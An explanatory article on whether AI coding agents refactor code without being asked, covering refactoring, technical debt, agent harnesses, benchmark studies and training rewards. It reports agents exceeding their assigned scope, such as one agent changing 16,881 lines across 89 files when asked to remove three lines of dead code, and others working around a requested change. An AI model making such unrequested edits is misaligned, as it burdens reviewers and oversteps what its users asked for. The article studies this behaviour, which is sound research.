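# Do AI coding agents refactor without being asked, and who pays for the technical debt they leave?

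## Refactoring, technical debt and how a coding agent works

AI coding agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, are language models that read, edit and run code in a loop until they finish an assigned task. People mostly ask them to change what the software does, for example by adding a feature or fixing a bug. Each change also makes the code slightly easier or harder to modify later, but people usually don't mention this in their requests.

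There are three separate questions here: whether agents improve the structure of code without being asked, whether they choose the right improvements, and whether the poor structure they leave behind slows later work. The answer to one doesn't determine the answers to the others. An agent that constantly restructures code can still make it worse, and one that never does might cause no harm because nobody opens those files again.

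### Refactoring

Refactoring means changing how code is organised without changing what it does. Martin Fowler, whose book made the practice popular, includes in his definition that the change should make the software easier to understand and modify. Programmers refactor in small steps and keep the program working after each one, which limits how much can go wrong in any single step.

Take an imaginary shop. Two of its functions work out a price, and both contain the same lines for the members' discount:

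```python
def invoice_total(order):
    price = order.subtotal
    if order.customer.is_member:
        price = price * 0.9
    return price + order.shipping

def quote_total(order):
    price = order.subtotal
    if order.customer.is_member:
        price = price * 0.9
    return price
```

A programmer can move the shared lines into a function of their own, a refactoring that goes by the name Extract Method:

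```python
def member_price(order):
    price = order.subtotal
    if order.customer.is_member:
        price = price * 0.9
    return price

def invoice_total(order):
    return member_price(order) + order.shipping

def quote_total(order):
    return member_price(order)
```

Every order gets the same invoice and quote as before. The gain comes later, for example when the shop raises the discount to 15%. The second version has one line to edit, while in the first somebody has to find and edit two, and if they miss one, the shop's quotes stop matching its invoices.

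Fowler does not accept "refactoring" as a synonym for cleaning up code. A programmer who tidies the discount code and also starts rounding prices to the nearest cent has changed what the program does, so the change is not refactoring by his definition. Programmers usually check that behaviour has stayed the same by running a test suite, a set of small programs that call the code with known inputs and compare the results with the right answers. A passing suite is evidence only about the behaviour the tests cover.

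Refactoring also doesn't always improve code. In *Refactoring Tools*, Murphy-Hill and Black (2008) describe a method from Java's standard library that stores the number 128 in a variable called `offset` and uses the variable once. Replacing the variable with the number is a refactoring, and so is the reverse. Fowler's catalogue lists both. Keeping the variable is better if `offset` is about to be used again, but using the number directly might suit someone who likes concise code. Counting an agent's refactorings therefore can't show whether the code got better.

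Their larger example concerns Java's classes for reading and writing data. The class hierarchy mixes the direction of the data (in or out) with the place that holds it (a file or a block of memory). To support video, a programmer would have to add two classes, one for each direction, and would probably duplicate code between them. If the programmer first splits direction and storage into separate hierarchies, supporting video takes only one new class. The benefit of the split depends on somebody wanting video or another new kind of storage.

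Researchers also often measure how convoluted a function is by its cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through the code. Thomas McCabe introduced the measure in 1976. The working rule in the glossary entry *Cyclomatic Complexity* is to count the decision points (each `if`, each loop and so on) and add one. Both of the shop's original functions score 2. After the extraction, the shared function scores 2 and the other two score 1 each. The total is 4 before and after, although the extraction removed a duplicated rule, so researchers also need measures that look for duplication directly.

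### Flossing and root canals

Fowler refactors as part of his other programming work rather than scheduling it as a separate task in the project plan. Before adding a feature, he checks whether the existing code makes the addition easy, and if it doesn't, he reshapes the code first. Once the feature works, he often reshapes the result as well. Murphy-Hill and Black call this frequent refactoring, mixed in with other work, "floss refactoring." People know they ought to do it but put it off. In "root-canal refactoring," which is rare, programmers do almost nothing but refactor for a long stretch, usually because the code has already deteriorated.

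In *How We Refactor, and How We Know It*, Murphy-Hill, Parnin and Black (2009) studied the history of Eclipse, a large programming tool, to see whether programmers more often refactor alongside other changes or separately. Two of them compared 40 commits (saved sets of changes) by hand with the previous versions. After weighting the sample to match the whole history, they estimated that 30% of commits mixed refactoring with a change in behaviour and 3% contained only refactoring. They acknowledge that the sample is small. They also found that commit messages were a poor guide to refactoring. The 20 commits whose messages contained a word like "move" or "rename" held 63 refactorings, while the 20 without such a word held 112. Searching commit messages for refactoring will therefore miss much of what programmers do alongside other changes.

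In *Refactoring Runaway*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study what they call tangled refactoring, which is refactoring mixed into a change that has another purpose, such as a bug fix. On many teams, programmers submit new code as a pull request, a set of proposed edits that a colleague reviews before it joins the shared code. Tangled refactoring makes the review harder because the colleague has to separate the bug fix from the refactoring. The textbook advice is to put refactorings in separate commits. Programmers who floss, refactoring as they go, can still do this, but the Eclipse figures suggest that they seldom do.

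### Technical debt

Ward Cunningham introduced the comparison with debt in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (1992), a short report on a program for managing portfolios of short-term securities. His small team grew the program from a working prototype and rewrote its mature parts many times. Cunningham explains that too much immature code makes a program impossible to master, even if the code works and satisfies the customer. "Shipping first time code is like going into debt," he writes. A little debt speeds development, so long as the team soon repays it with a rewrite. Until then, all the time people spend on the not-quite-right code is interest, and enough of it can bring a whole engineering organisation to a standstill.

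Fowler later illustrated the idea with numbers in *Technical Debt* (2019). Suppose a confusing module adds two days to a feature that should take four. Those two days are interest. Cleaning up the module would take five days, which Fowler calls the principal. For one feature, cleaning up first takes nine days in total, against six without it. For three similar features, it takes 17 days against 18. In general, if the clean-up takes *R* days and the shortcut adds *i* days to each later change, cleaning up saves time once *n* × *i* exceeds *R*, where *n* is the number of changes.

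Nobody knows *n* in advance, and Fowler thinks estimates of the other two are also pretty poor. He advises reducing the debt gradually, by spending an extra couple of days on the first feature to lower the interest to perhaps one day on each later feature. This is floss refactoring, and it directs effort to the code that people change most.

Unlike a bank loan, which accrues interest over time, technical debt in a bad module creates extra work only when somebody has to change the module. Ugly code that nobody touches can be left as it is. The same shortcut may create no extra work or a great deal, depending on what people later need the software to do.

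### One session of a coding agent

A coding agent consists of a model, which produces text, and a program around it called the harness. The harness supplies the instructions and tools, runs the commands the model generates, and determines which ones need a person's permission. Claude Code and the Codex command-line program are both harnesses. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* and Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) describe nearly the same design.

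Suppose the shop still has its duplicated discount, and a user asks the agent to raise the members' discount to 15%. The harness puts a good deal of text before the request. In Codex, according to Bolin, this text includes general instructions for the model, a list of tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, and any instructions that the user or the project keeps on file. A standing instruction is any part of this text that goes into every session, regardless of the task.

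The agent then works in a loop. The model outputs either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command to run. The harness carries out any tool call, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. In Anthropic's example, a user asks Claude to fix failing tests. Claude might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them and run the tests again.

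In the shop example, a search for the discount would find it in two places, and several different patches could look finished. The agent could edit both numbers, or extract the shared function and edit one number. It could also change the invoice but miss the quote, and every test would still pass if nobody had written one for quotes. The loop stops when the model writes a closing message instead of calling a tool. The user gets that message along with the edited code, which is the main product.

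A single request can set off hundreds of tool calls, but a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the window fills up, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost when this happens, so an initial request to "keep the patch small" may not last through a long job.

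A session is one such conversation, with its own context window. Claude Code saves a transcript on the user's machine, and the user can reopen it to continue the session, but a new session starts without it. If a colleague has another agent edit the same file next month, that agent will normally have the code, the commit history and any explanation in the pull request, but not the first agent's search results or the patches it might have written instead.

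Some text does carry over from one session to the next. People write build commands, naming conventions and rules such as "always do X" in instruction files, which Claude Code looks for under the names CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md. Claude also writes its own notes, based on the user's corrections and preferences, and the first 200 lines or 25 KB of the notes' index (whichever limit comes first) load at the start of each session. These notes are stored in a folder on the user's machine. A cloud session works from a fresh copy of the repository and, according to Anthropic's glossary, does not read that folder. Anthropic describes both kinds of file as context rather than enforced configuration, so Claude may not always follow them, and it advises keeping each instruction file under 200 lines because Claude follows longer ones less reliably. A warning that the discount rule is in two places would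 reach the next session if a person or the agent had written it down.

### Four ways a refactoring can start

An agent may refactor at a user's request, under a standing instruction, as part of a scheduled job, or on its own initiative. People use the phrase "without explicit prompting" for all of these, but it means something different in each case.

If a user asks for a refactoring, the prompting is explicit, and the remaining question is how well the agent chose and carried it out. A vague request such as "clean up the pricing code" still asks for something but leaves the agent to choose the functions and the operation, so only that choice is unprompted. It is often hard to tell from public code what the user typed. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Refactoring* that 26.1% of agents' commits to Java projects explicitly targeted refactoring, but such a commit may not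 show whether a person asked for it.

A standing instruction can lead an agent to refactor when the user doesn't expect it. Suppose a colleague added the line "move repeated logic into a shared function before you finish" to the shop's instruction file a year ago. A new employee who asks for the 15% discount may also get an extracted function and think the agent wrote it on its own initiative. The instruction could also come from the vendor. Anthropic tells users that when Claude follows a rule they didn't write, such as adding a co-author line to a commit, the harness may have inserted the rule. "Without prompting" here therefore means only that this user didn't ask for the work today. A standing instruction can also forbid the extra work.

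An agent running a scheduled job still follows a prompt that somebody wrote in full, possibly months before. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* describes agents that start on a timer or after an event, with nobody present, and gives the example of an hourly check of a feedback channel for bug reports. OpenAI's *Automations* (2026) describes scheduled tasks for Codex, some of which return to an earlier conversation and keep its context. A weekly job that looks for duplicated functions and proposes to merge them would work the same way. It would be closer to "root canal" refactoring, done as a separate task, than to "floss" refactoring, done in the course of other work. Scripted runs can also start with less context than an ordinary session. Claude Code's bare mode, which Anthropic recommends for scripts, skips both the project's CLAUDE.md and the agent's own notes, so any rule about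 structure has to be in the job's prompt.

An agent refactors on its own initiative when neither the task nor any standing instruction asks it to. Strictly speaking, only this is unrequested refactoring, and it takes some work to isolate. Tian and colleagues read the titles and descriptions of all 128 Java issues in their benchmark to confirm that none was mainly a request to refactor. That check covers the task but not anything the harness adds to it.

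They also leave out restructuring that an issue implicitly requires, though it isn't always clear what counts as required. Fowler restructures code before adding a feature because he usually finds that the whole job goes faster. If an agent extracts the shared discount function to change the rate in one place, reviewers may disagree about whether that was part of the job, since the patch touches code that nobody mentioned.

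## Whether agents refactor when the task does not ask for it

Testing whether agents refactor unprompted requires tasks that ask for something else and a way to detect refactoring in the results. Tian and colleagues used 128 bug reports and feature requests for Java projects from the Multi-SWE-bench benchmark. The benchmark also includes the patch that each project's developers wrote for the same issue, so the researchers could compare agents with human developers.

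### Agents and developers on the same issues

The agents' patches came from three harnesses (SWE-agent, OpenHands and Agentless), each running 12 models from 2024 and early 2025, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of 4,608 attempts, 441 produced no patch and 474 produced one that didn't fit the code. Tian and colleagues also dropped two patches that rolled a whole project back to an older version. They searched the remaining 3,691 patches with RefactoringMiner, a program that compares the structure of code before and after a change and recognises more than 100 types of refactoring.

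The program detected at least one refactoring in 21.43% of the agents' patches and in 36.72% of the developers'. Agents averaged 0.66 refactorings per patch, compared with 1.75 for developers. So agents sometimes refactor when an issue doesn't ask for it, but less than developers do.

In their counts, agents were more likely to refactor on issues where the developers did, but even then only 30% of the agents' patches contained a refactoring (398 of 1,340). Where the developers did not refactor, 17% of the agents' patches contained a refactoring (393 of 2,351).

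The harness made a large difference. SWE-agent's patches contained refactoring 25.85% of the time, Agentless's 22.04% and OpenHands's 14.68%. SWE-agent's high rate fits Tian and colleagues' suggestion that agents refactor more when the harness gives them more freedom, but OpenHands's low rate does not. Both let the model choose its own steps, whereas Agentless runs a fixed sequence of finding the fault, editing the code and checking the result. Across models, the rate ranged from 11.46% for Doubao-1.5-pro to 28.78% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all of them refactored less often than the developers.

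The task required some of these refactorings. Suppose the shop wants its members' discount to depend on the date. The discount function then needs the date as an input, and RefactoringMiner would report this change as an Add Parameter refactoring, even though the feature requires it. To separate such cases, Tian and colleagues used two models to assess whether each refactoring was necessary for the issue and whether it was safe. DeepSeek-V3.2 classified 46% of the refactorings as unnecessary, and Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 58% as unnecessary.

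DeepSeek flagged at least one unnecessary or unsafe refactoring in 561 patches (15% of all the agents' patches), and Gemini flagged at least one in 399 (11%). If these labels are correct, strictly unrequested refactoring can't be more common than that in this sample. But nobody checked the labels against human judgements on a large scale, and the models didn't assess the developers' patches, so there is no comparable figure for developers.

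### Runaway patches

The phrase "refactoring runaway" describes a pull request that Tian and colleagues found on GitHub, outside the benchmark. The issue asked for the removal of three lines of dead code (code that never runs). The agent changed 16,881 lines in 89 files, and the project's developers compared the result to a "buffer overflow," a serious type of security flaw.

In another pull request, the agent only had to raise a timeout so that an unreliable test would stop failing. It made so many other changes that a developer replied, "defensive coding is not required in test code," and asked for the smallest possible change. The developers wanted the extra refactoring removed before they continued with the patch.

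These two cases show how bad unrequested refactoring can get, but not how often that happens. In the benchmark, agent patches contained fewer than one refactoring on average.

### Refactorings and broken builds

Java code has to compile before it can run, and it won't compile if its parts don't fit together. After adjusting for the difficulty of the issue, the model, the harness, the size of the patch and its overlap with the developers' patch, Tian and colleagues found that the odds of compiling were 58% lower for patches with a refactoring. A patch that would otherwise have a 60% chance of compiling would have about a 39% chance. They found no significant difference in whether a patch resolved the issue.

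The type of refactoring mattered more than whether any refactoring occurred. Refactorings of whole Java methods (functions that belong to a class) were associated with 77% lower odds of compiling and 78% lower odds of resolving the issue. Refactorings that removed something, such as an unused parameter, were associated with higher odds of both.

In one example, changing an existing method broke the build. An issue for the jackson-databind library called for a new version of the `deserialize` method, with three inputs instead of two. The 22 successful agent patches added the new version and left the old one unchanged. An agent running Qwen2.5-72B instead added the third input to the existing method. This removed the two-input version, which the parent class requires every subclass to have, so the patch did not compile.

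RefactoringMiner labels this edit Add Parameter, but the agent was trying to build the feature and got it wrong. In another case, an agent running GPT-4o wrote a correct fix for the Gson library but pasted part of an unrelated test over the top of the source file, which RefactoringMiner reported as Move Class. If RefactoringMiner often mislabels botched edits as refactorings, those edits account for part of the link between refactoring and broken builds. The statistical adjustments can't remove this problem because it is a measurement error.

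Tian and colleagues also built a repair step, RefUntangle, that runs after the agent has finished. A model first labels each refactoring as one to keep (necessary and safe), fix (necessary but unsafe) or remove (unnecessary). In a second request, the model writes a revised patch. In the Gson example, RefUntangle removed the pasted test and kept the fix, and the new patch passed every test.

Running RefUntangle on flagged patches that had not resolved their issue increased the share that compiled from 19.75% to 29.62% with DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 18.92% to 47.03% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only 6 of 476 patches with DeepSeek and 16 of 370 with Gemini went on to pass all their tests. The comparison is with the original patches, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from undoing refactorings. A second model asked only to repair the broken patch might have fixed some of the same errors.

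### Refactoring in public repositories

Researchers can study many more agent changes in public repositories than in benchmarks, but they usually see only the code and the commit message, whereas a benchmark also gives them the agent's exact task. Horikawa and colleagues examined 14,998 commits that agents had made to Java files in 1,613 projects and used RefactoringMiner to find 51,412 refactorings. An earlier version of the study reported far lower counts, and other papers still cite its total of 15,451 refactorings.

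The 26.1% of commits that "explicitly targeted refactoring" are those in which RefactoringMiner found at least one refactoring and the commit message matched one of 87 phrases that programmers use when they describe refactoring. Some of these phrases are very broad, such as any word beginning with "Add" or "Fix". If an agent added a student discount, renamed one variable along the way and wrote "Add student discount" as the commit message, the commit would count as explicit refactoring. When Horikawa and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini classify these 3,907 commits by purpose, it classified 11.4% of them as bug fixing.

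Of the 5,789 commits in the study that contained a refactoring, 3,907 declared it. The other 1,882 did not mention it, so an estimated 17% of the 11,091 commits without a declaration contained a refactoring. The true share is probably higher, because the broad phrases put commits like the discount example in the declared group.

Horikawa and colleagues' finding that declared commits contain far more refactorings than the others mostly follows from how they defined the groups. Every declared commit has at least one refactoring, whereas 83% of the others have none. Among commits that contain refactoring, the undeclared ones average 10.0 operations and the declared ones 8.3, although a few huge commits can distort such averages. Agents that refactor without mentioning it in the commit message are therefore not necessarily doing only a little of it, and the study of Eclipse found the same for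 human programmers.

The 17% is not the rate of unrequested refactoring, because a user or an instruction file may have asked for the work without the commit message showing it. A person may also have edited the agent's code before committing it. Horikawa and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell who started a refactoring, and they say they are studying collaboration between people and AI. Their sample also comes mostly from OpenAI's Codex, which made 89.3% of the commits, while Claude Code made only 0.6%.

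Other comparisons with human programmers give mixed results. Ottenhof, Penner and colleagues (2026), in *How do Agents Refactor*, found refactoring in 15.7% of 2,626 agent commits and 17.66% of 6,466 human commits. The human commits came from projects with no updates since January 2021, before coding agents were in use. Codex's rate, 17.29%, was close to the human rate. Claude Code refactored in 22 of 37 commits, but that sample is too small to conclude much from. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study of pull requests in which agents refactored more often than people (24.9% versus 14.9%).

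These studies compare agents and developers working on different projects and tasks. If users give agents more clean-up jobs than developers give themselves, agents will appear more likely to refactor than they are. Only Tian and colleagues compared agents and developers on the same issues, so their finding that agents refactor less is the best evidence of how likely agents are to refactor, at least for models of that period.

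### What kinds of refactoring agents make

In the issue fixes, agents and developers also favoured different refactorings. Developers most often used Extract Method, which appeared in 18 of their 128 patches. Agents most often used Extract Variable, which gives a name to part of a longer expression.

In the shop's original code, Extract Variable might replace `price * 0.9` with a variable called `discounted_price`. This makes the line easier to read but leaves the discount rule in two places, whereas Extract Method would move it into one.

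Tian and colleagues also emphasise that agents used 73 types of refactoring and developers only 46. But they compared 3,691 agent patches with 128 human ones, and a larger sample will turn up more of the rare types. Agents used only 36 types with OpenHands and 35 with Agentless, although each framework had about 1,000 patches or more.

The public commits show a smaller difference. Horikawa and colleagues sorted the declared refactorings by how much of the code they touch. Low-level refactorings, which stay inside the body of a method, made up 27.6% of the agents' total and 24.4% of a human comparison set. High-level ones, which include any change to the part of a class or method that other code can see, such as renaming a method, made up 52.4% and 54.9%. The clearest gap was in renaming variables, which made up 7.6% of agents' refactorings and 3.3% of people's.

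By contrast, Ottenhof and colleagues found that the agents' five most common refactorings all involved annotations, which are labels such as `@Override` that programmers attach to Java code. However, 46% of the agents' refactorings came from Claude Code's 22 refactoring commits, and over 91% of those were annotation changes, so a few bulk edits shaped the overall result. Codex and Copilot were closer to the developers in the variety of their refactorings.

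Agents and people also seem to refactor for different reasons. Horikawa and colleagues found that removing duplication was the purpose of 1.1% of agents' refactoring commits, compared with 13.7% for people, and maintainability was the purpose of 52.5%, compared with 11.7% for people. But the human figures come from research on developers at Microsoft, while the agents' figures come from a model that labelled commits from their messages. "Maintainability" was also a catch-all. When two people labelled a sample by hand, 8 of their 12 disagreements involved it. Some commits that removed duplicated code may well have been labelled "maintainability".

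Horikawa and colleagues counted "smells" before and after each declared refactoring. Smells are patterns that often indicate poor structure, such as very long methods or classes that depend on each other in a circle. The median change in the number of smells was zero. Some refactorings did shrink the class they started from. Extracting a subclass cut it by a median of 87.5 lines, but many of those lines move to the new class, and the researchers didn't add up the lines in both. On a similar measure, the median change for human developers was also zero in the commits that Ottenhof and colleagues studied.

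### Choosing a large refactoring

To test how well agents choose what to improve, researchers have to ask for an improvement and let the agent decide which one to make. The results therefore don't show how often agents refactor without being asked.

*CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 large refactorings that developers had made in 87 open-source projects. They average 92 files and about 2,600 changed lines, far bigger than anything in the issue fixes. Each agent received the code as it was before the refactoring, with either a detailed or an open version of the task. The detailed version explained what to change in about 1,900 characters. The open version named only a focus area, such as "Improve internal organization and naming", in an average of 38 characters.

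The researchers scored each result with an alignment score:

alignment = tests passed (1 or 0) × share of rules satisfied

An agent's score is the share of rules its refactoring satisfies, or 0 if the project's test suite does worse than it did around the human refactoring. Each task has about 81 rules describing patterns in the code. On average, 63 describe old patterns that should disappear and 18 describe new ones that should appear. The developers' own refactoring scores 1 by construction.

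The rules allow some variety. In one task, the developers replaced a central helper function with several smaller ones. The rule for the new pattern accepts any function whose name starts with `use` and ends with `Store`, so an agent doesn't have to guess the exact names.

Thillen and colleagues also tried two ways of helping agents with the open version. In one, the agent wrote a plan and then carried it out in a fresh session. In the other, the agent wrote five plans, and a judge that had seen the detailed description picked the closest one. These are the average alignment scores, in percent:

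| Model | Detailed instructions | Focus area only | Plan first | Judge picks from five plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 69.6 | 7.9 | 15.1 | 20.6 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 34.4 | 7.2 | 9.8 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.1 | 6.2 | 10.7 | 10.1 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 30.5 | 7.0 | 3.4 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 10.7 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

When given only a focus area, no model scored above 7.9%. GPT-5.2 passed the tests in 87% of these tasks, more often than with detailed instructions, so broken code wasn't the main reason for the low scores. It satisfied only 10.6% of the rules, mostly making different changes from the developers' or far fewer of them. Its patches averaged about 630 lines, while the developers' averaged about 1,950, counted the same way.

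Planning roughly doubled GPT-5.2's score and brought its patches up to about 1,670 lines, but with only 100 tasks, the margins of error for its scores with and without planning overlap. MiniMax M2.7 scored lower with planning. GPT-5.2's score rose to 20.6% when a judge picked from five of its plans, so those plans often included one closer to the developers' choice than the plan it would have written alone. Users can't get this help in practice, because the judge already knows what the developers chose.

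Thillen and colleagues compared a sample of patches with the originals and found four recurring failures:

- **Fixing on a detail.** For the testing library Mockito, the focus area was "Improve internal organization and naming." The developers had split one large package into five. Without a plan, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected spelling mistakes in class names and made other small edits. GPT-5.2 created all five packages only after the judge had picked its plan.
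- **Working around the problem.** For Amazon's command-line tool, the developers had moved 178 test files from an outside package to one built into Python. GPT-5.2 added a small file that made the old imports keep working, and left all 178 test files as they were.
- **Replacing text indiscriminately.** Claude Sonnet 4.5 often ran search-and-replace commands over a whole project, which sometimes left it in a state that would not build.
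- **Working on another part of the system.** For the database tool Bytebase, the request was "Refactor routing system." The developers had tidied the names of routes in the user interface, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 reorganised the routing on the server.

Agents did much better when the focus area pointed to one obvious change. For a Go library, the request was to "Modernize type declarations across the codebase." The developers had replaced an old way of writing a type with `any` everywhere. GPT-5.2 satisfied all of the rules without a plan, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 satisfied 93.3%.

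### Other choices could also be right

The Bytebase task also shows the main weakness of the alignment score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to refactor the routing system without being told which one, so the server was a reasonable place to start. It scored zero because the developers happened to be working on the other one. The standard prompt also ruled out clarifying questions, which a colleague would probably have asked.

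Thillen and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't capture every valid refactoring. They had a model filter out rules that enforced an arbitrary choice, then a human expert checked 30 rules. Of the 19 the filter had kept, the expert thought 5 were still too restrictive. In the command-line tool task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly updated 144 of the 178 test files but satisfied only 15.6% of the rules, a score the researchers call "a bit harsh." It had left some files unchanged and hadn't followed the project's convention when importing the new package.

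There is also some evidence that models do better work when they can choose the type of refactoring. *Refactoring with LLMs* (Chen Kuang Piao, Paul and colleagues, 2025) gave two models either a specific type of refactoring to perform or only the general goal. The models often produced better code, for example less complex code, when they had only the goal. But the models were GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, the tasks were much smaller than CodeTaste's, and lower complexity doesn't show that a project's developers would have wanted the change.

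The objection matters less for the rules about old patterns, which an agent can satisfy with any replacement that deals with the same problem. GPT-5.2 still satisfied only 10.3% of these rules when it was given just a focus area. So the low scores are mostly due to agents choosing another problem or leaving most of the old code in place, not to agents solving the same problem in a different style. Choosing another problem may be sensible, but leaving the old code in place is hard to defend as an alternative design.

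A human baseline would help to interpret the 7.9% score. Experienced developers given the same 38 characters might not match the original refactoring very often either, and Thillen and colleagues say they can't predict how high a person would score. Until somebody measures this, 7.9% can't be read as "92% worse than a human." The Mockito and command-line cases are better evidence of poor judgement, because the agents' changes there clearly fell short of the request.

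Even when instructions tell an agent exactly what to refactor, it may fail to make the change correctly. *SWE-Refactor* (Xu, Yang and Chen, 2026) specified both the method to change and the type of refactoring. An agent running GPT-5.1-Codex succeeded on only 39.4% of the tasks that combined two operations, such as extracting a method and moving it to another class.

Newer models may do better at both. LogicStar's *CodeTaste* leaderboard lists only the five models in the table, so it doesn't show whether later ones choose better. In Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, which tests refactoring on request, the best score was 48.57, for Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. Snorkel AI's benchmark (2026) comes closer to measuring judgement. It has a basic solve rate, which depends only on whether the code behaves correctly, and a "tasteful" rate, which also depends on whether the code is bloated and follows the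 project's usual practices. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the best basic rate, but Claude Fable 5 had the best tasteful rate when each model had three attempts.

The evidence suggests that agents make small changes nobody asked for, often to a name or a single expression, but seldom choose the large structural change that a project's developers chose. On CodeTaste, they seldom chose it even when asked to improve the code. The evidence on small edits comes mostly from agents of 2024 and 2025, and the evidence on large refactorings from models up to early 2026.

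## What training teaches agents about unrequested improvements

A coding agent's behavior depends partly on its prompt and partly on its model's training, which usually has three stages. The model first learns to predict text and code written by people, then learns from examples and ratings of good answers, and finally practises on coding tasks graded by a program. Each stage provides a different signal about unrequested refactoring. Few studies isolate the effect of one stage, so many claims about these effects are inferences from how the training works.

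### Pretraining on human code

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large collection of text that includes public code. It gets better at predicting what programmers did, whether or not the code is good. If they often tidied up while fixing bugs, the model should sometimes do the same when it continues their work.

Programmers sometimes mix refactoring with other changes in the same commit. Tian and colleagues cite research that found this "tangled" refactoring in about 15.8% of commits, and another study in which only about half of the code in bug-fixing commits contributed directly to the fix. They suggest that agents "may inherit" this habit but didn't test the idea. Their results fit it loosely at best, since agents refactored less often than developers on the same issues.

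The form of the training data probably matters too. A commit can show a programmer moving a discount rule into a shared function, while the finished file shows only the function. A model could learn from finished files what tidy code looks like without learning when programmers choose to tidy it.

Nobody seems to have published a direct test, which would mean giving the same issues to a pretrained model and its tuned versions, then counting the refactorings each makes.

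### Instruction tuning and preference training

In instruction tuning, the model learns to imitate good responses to example requests. Preference training uses judgements of which responses are better. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes its best-known form, in which the laboratory trains a second model to reflect human preferences and uses that model's scores as the reward.

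Both methods favour doing what the user asked, but their effect on unrequested work is less clear. Some raters may dislike a patch that changes code they never mentioned, while others may see the extra changes as thorough.

In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) labelled stretches of real coding sessions as positive, neutral or negative, based on how users reacted. Execution errors accounted for 56.6% of the reasons for negative labels and misunderstandings for 21.1%. All other reasons made up the remaining 22.3%, so complaints about agents doing too much can't have been very common.

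The team then trained a model to move towards the positive stretches and away from the negative ones. It solved 59.8% of the issues in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, compared with 54.2% for a model trained only to imitate the sessions. The team also scored both models' behaviour in six categories, including "Overaction". On issues the models solved, scores improved in all six, but only by 0.5% to 6.8%. At least one laboratory therefore counts overaction as a fault, though this training didn't change it much.

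Preference training can also have the opposite effect by encouraging longer output. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, describes earlier research in which most of the improvement in reward came from longer responses. That research didn't examine code quality, so this is only a possible reason for bulky patches.

### Reinforcement learning graded by tests

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the behaviour in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. For coding agents, the score is usually an outcome reward, which depends only on the final result. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a reward for passing all the tests "a standard recipe". The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends using test results as the main reward for fixing issues whenever a project has tests.

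The tests often come from real projects. The Qwen Team starts with a pull request that developers have accepted, separates the fix from the tests and restores the code to its earlier state. The tests must fail on the old code and pass with the developers' fix. Because they check behaviour, a patch that changes the shop's discount in two places gets the same result as one that first moves the discount into a shared function.

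Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, explain what this means for GRPO, a widely used training method. GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group, then encourages attempts above the average and discourages those below it. If 12 of 16 attempts pass, the average reward is 0.75. In the version Dong and colleagues use, each passing attempt is then weighted 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, and each failing one −0.75. All 12 passing patches get the same weight, however tidy or messy they are.

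Other outcome rewards affect refactoring differently. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), agents earn partial credit for each requirement they meet but can lose that credit for regressions (breaking something that used to work). This presumably discourages optional changes to working code. In *SWE-RL* (2025), Wei, Duchenne and colleagues at Meta used a simple rule-based reward for how closely a patch resembles the developers' own. Refactoring should increase that reward only where the developers did much the same refactoring.

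AI labs also train some models to refactor on request. According to Thillen and colleagues, OpenAI reports training and evaluating its models on large refactoring tasks but hasn't disclosed its evaluation method. Such training could make an agent better at refactoring without making it more likely to refactor when the user has asked for something else.

### When refactoring pays under an outcome reward

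Suppose, for illustration, that a minimal patch passes the hidden tests with probability 0.80. If the agent refactors first, it has more chances to break something, and the probability falls to 0.76. A reward that depends only on passing those tests, and counts nothing after the task ends, favours the minimal patch by 0.04.

Now suppose the reward also counts a follow-up task on the same code, with weight *w*. The next agent succeeds with probability 0.50 after the minimal patch and 0.60 after the refactoring. The expected rewards are:

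minimal patch: 0.80 + 0.50*w*

refactoring first: 0.76 + 0.60*w*

Refactoring scores higher when 0.10*w* is greater than 0.04, which means *w* must be above 0.4. This threshold is the loss on the first task divided by the gain on the later one. With five such follow-up tasks, each would only need a weight above 0.08. But if refactoring raised later success only from 0.50 to 0.52, a single follow-up would have to count more than twice as much as the original task.

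The example assumes that refactoring hurts the first task, which isn't always true. Tian and colleagues found no significant link between refactoring and whether a patch resolved its issue, and Fowler often finishes the whole job faster by refactoring before he adds a feature. If refactoring first also helps an agent, an outcome reward reinforces it even when *w* is zero. This kind of reward encourages whatever helps to pass the current tests, including refactoring when it does, but gives no credit for benefits that arrive later.

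### Training on tests alone can make patches bigger

An outcome reward doesn't favour small patches either. *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes training two small models to repair bugs in Python and in Verilog, a language for designing chips. One version of the reward depended only on whether the repair was correct. The other also penalised correct repairs that made large edits, once the model was solving a task reliably. The table shows the results for the larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. A repair counts as "correct and minimal" if it passes the tests with an edit no larger than the reference fix.

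| Training | Python: correct | Python: correct and minimal | Verilog: correct | Verilog: correct and minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Reward for correctness only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Reward for correctness and small edits | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

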